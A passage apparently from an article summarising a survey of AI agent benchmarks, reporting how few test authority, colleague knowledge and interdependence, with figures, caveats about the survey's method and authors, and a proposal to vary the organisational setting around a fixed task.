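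The 27 benchmarks that include authority usually simplify it, and in 11 of them it is a written policy. The customer-service test τ²-bench, for example, has a rule for when the agent must transfer the user to a human. An agent can pass such a test by following the rule, without working out for itself that a case is beyond its authority. Information is scattered or contradictory in 66 benchmarks, but colleagues hold the missing knowledge in only 4 of them.

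A language model sorted the benchmarks, mostly from their papers, so it will have missed features the papers don't mention. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which supplies experts and data for testing AI and so has an interest in demand for new benchmarks. Coverage is improving, from 1 of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 in 2026.

Barres and colleagues suggest keeping the technical task roughly constant while varying the organization around it. τ²-bench already varies interdependence this way, and agents succeeded much less often when they had to guide a user through the steps than when they acted alone. Researchers could test referral with the same method, by giving agents a faulty subtask with and without someone to ask.
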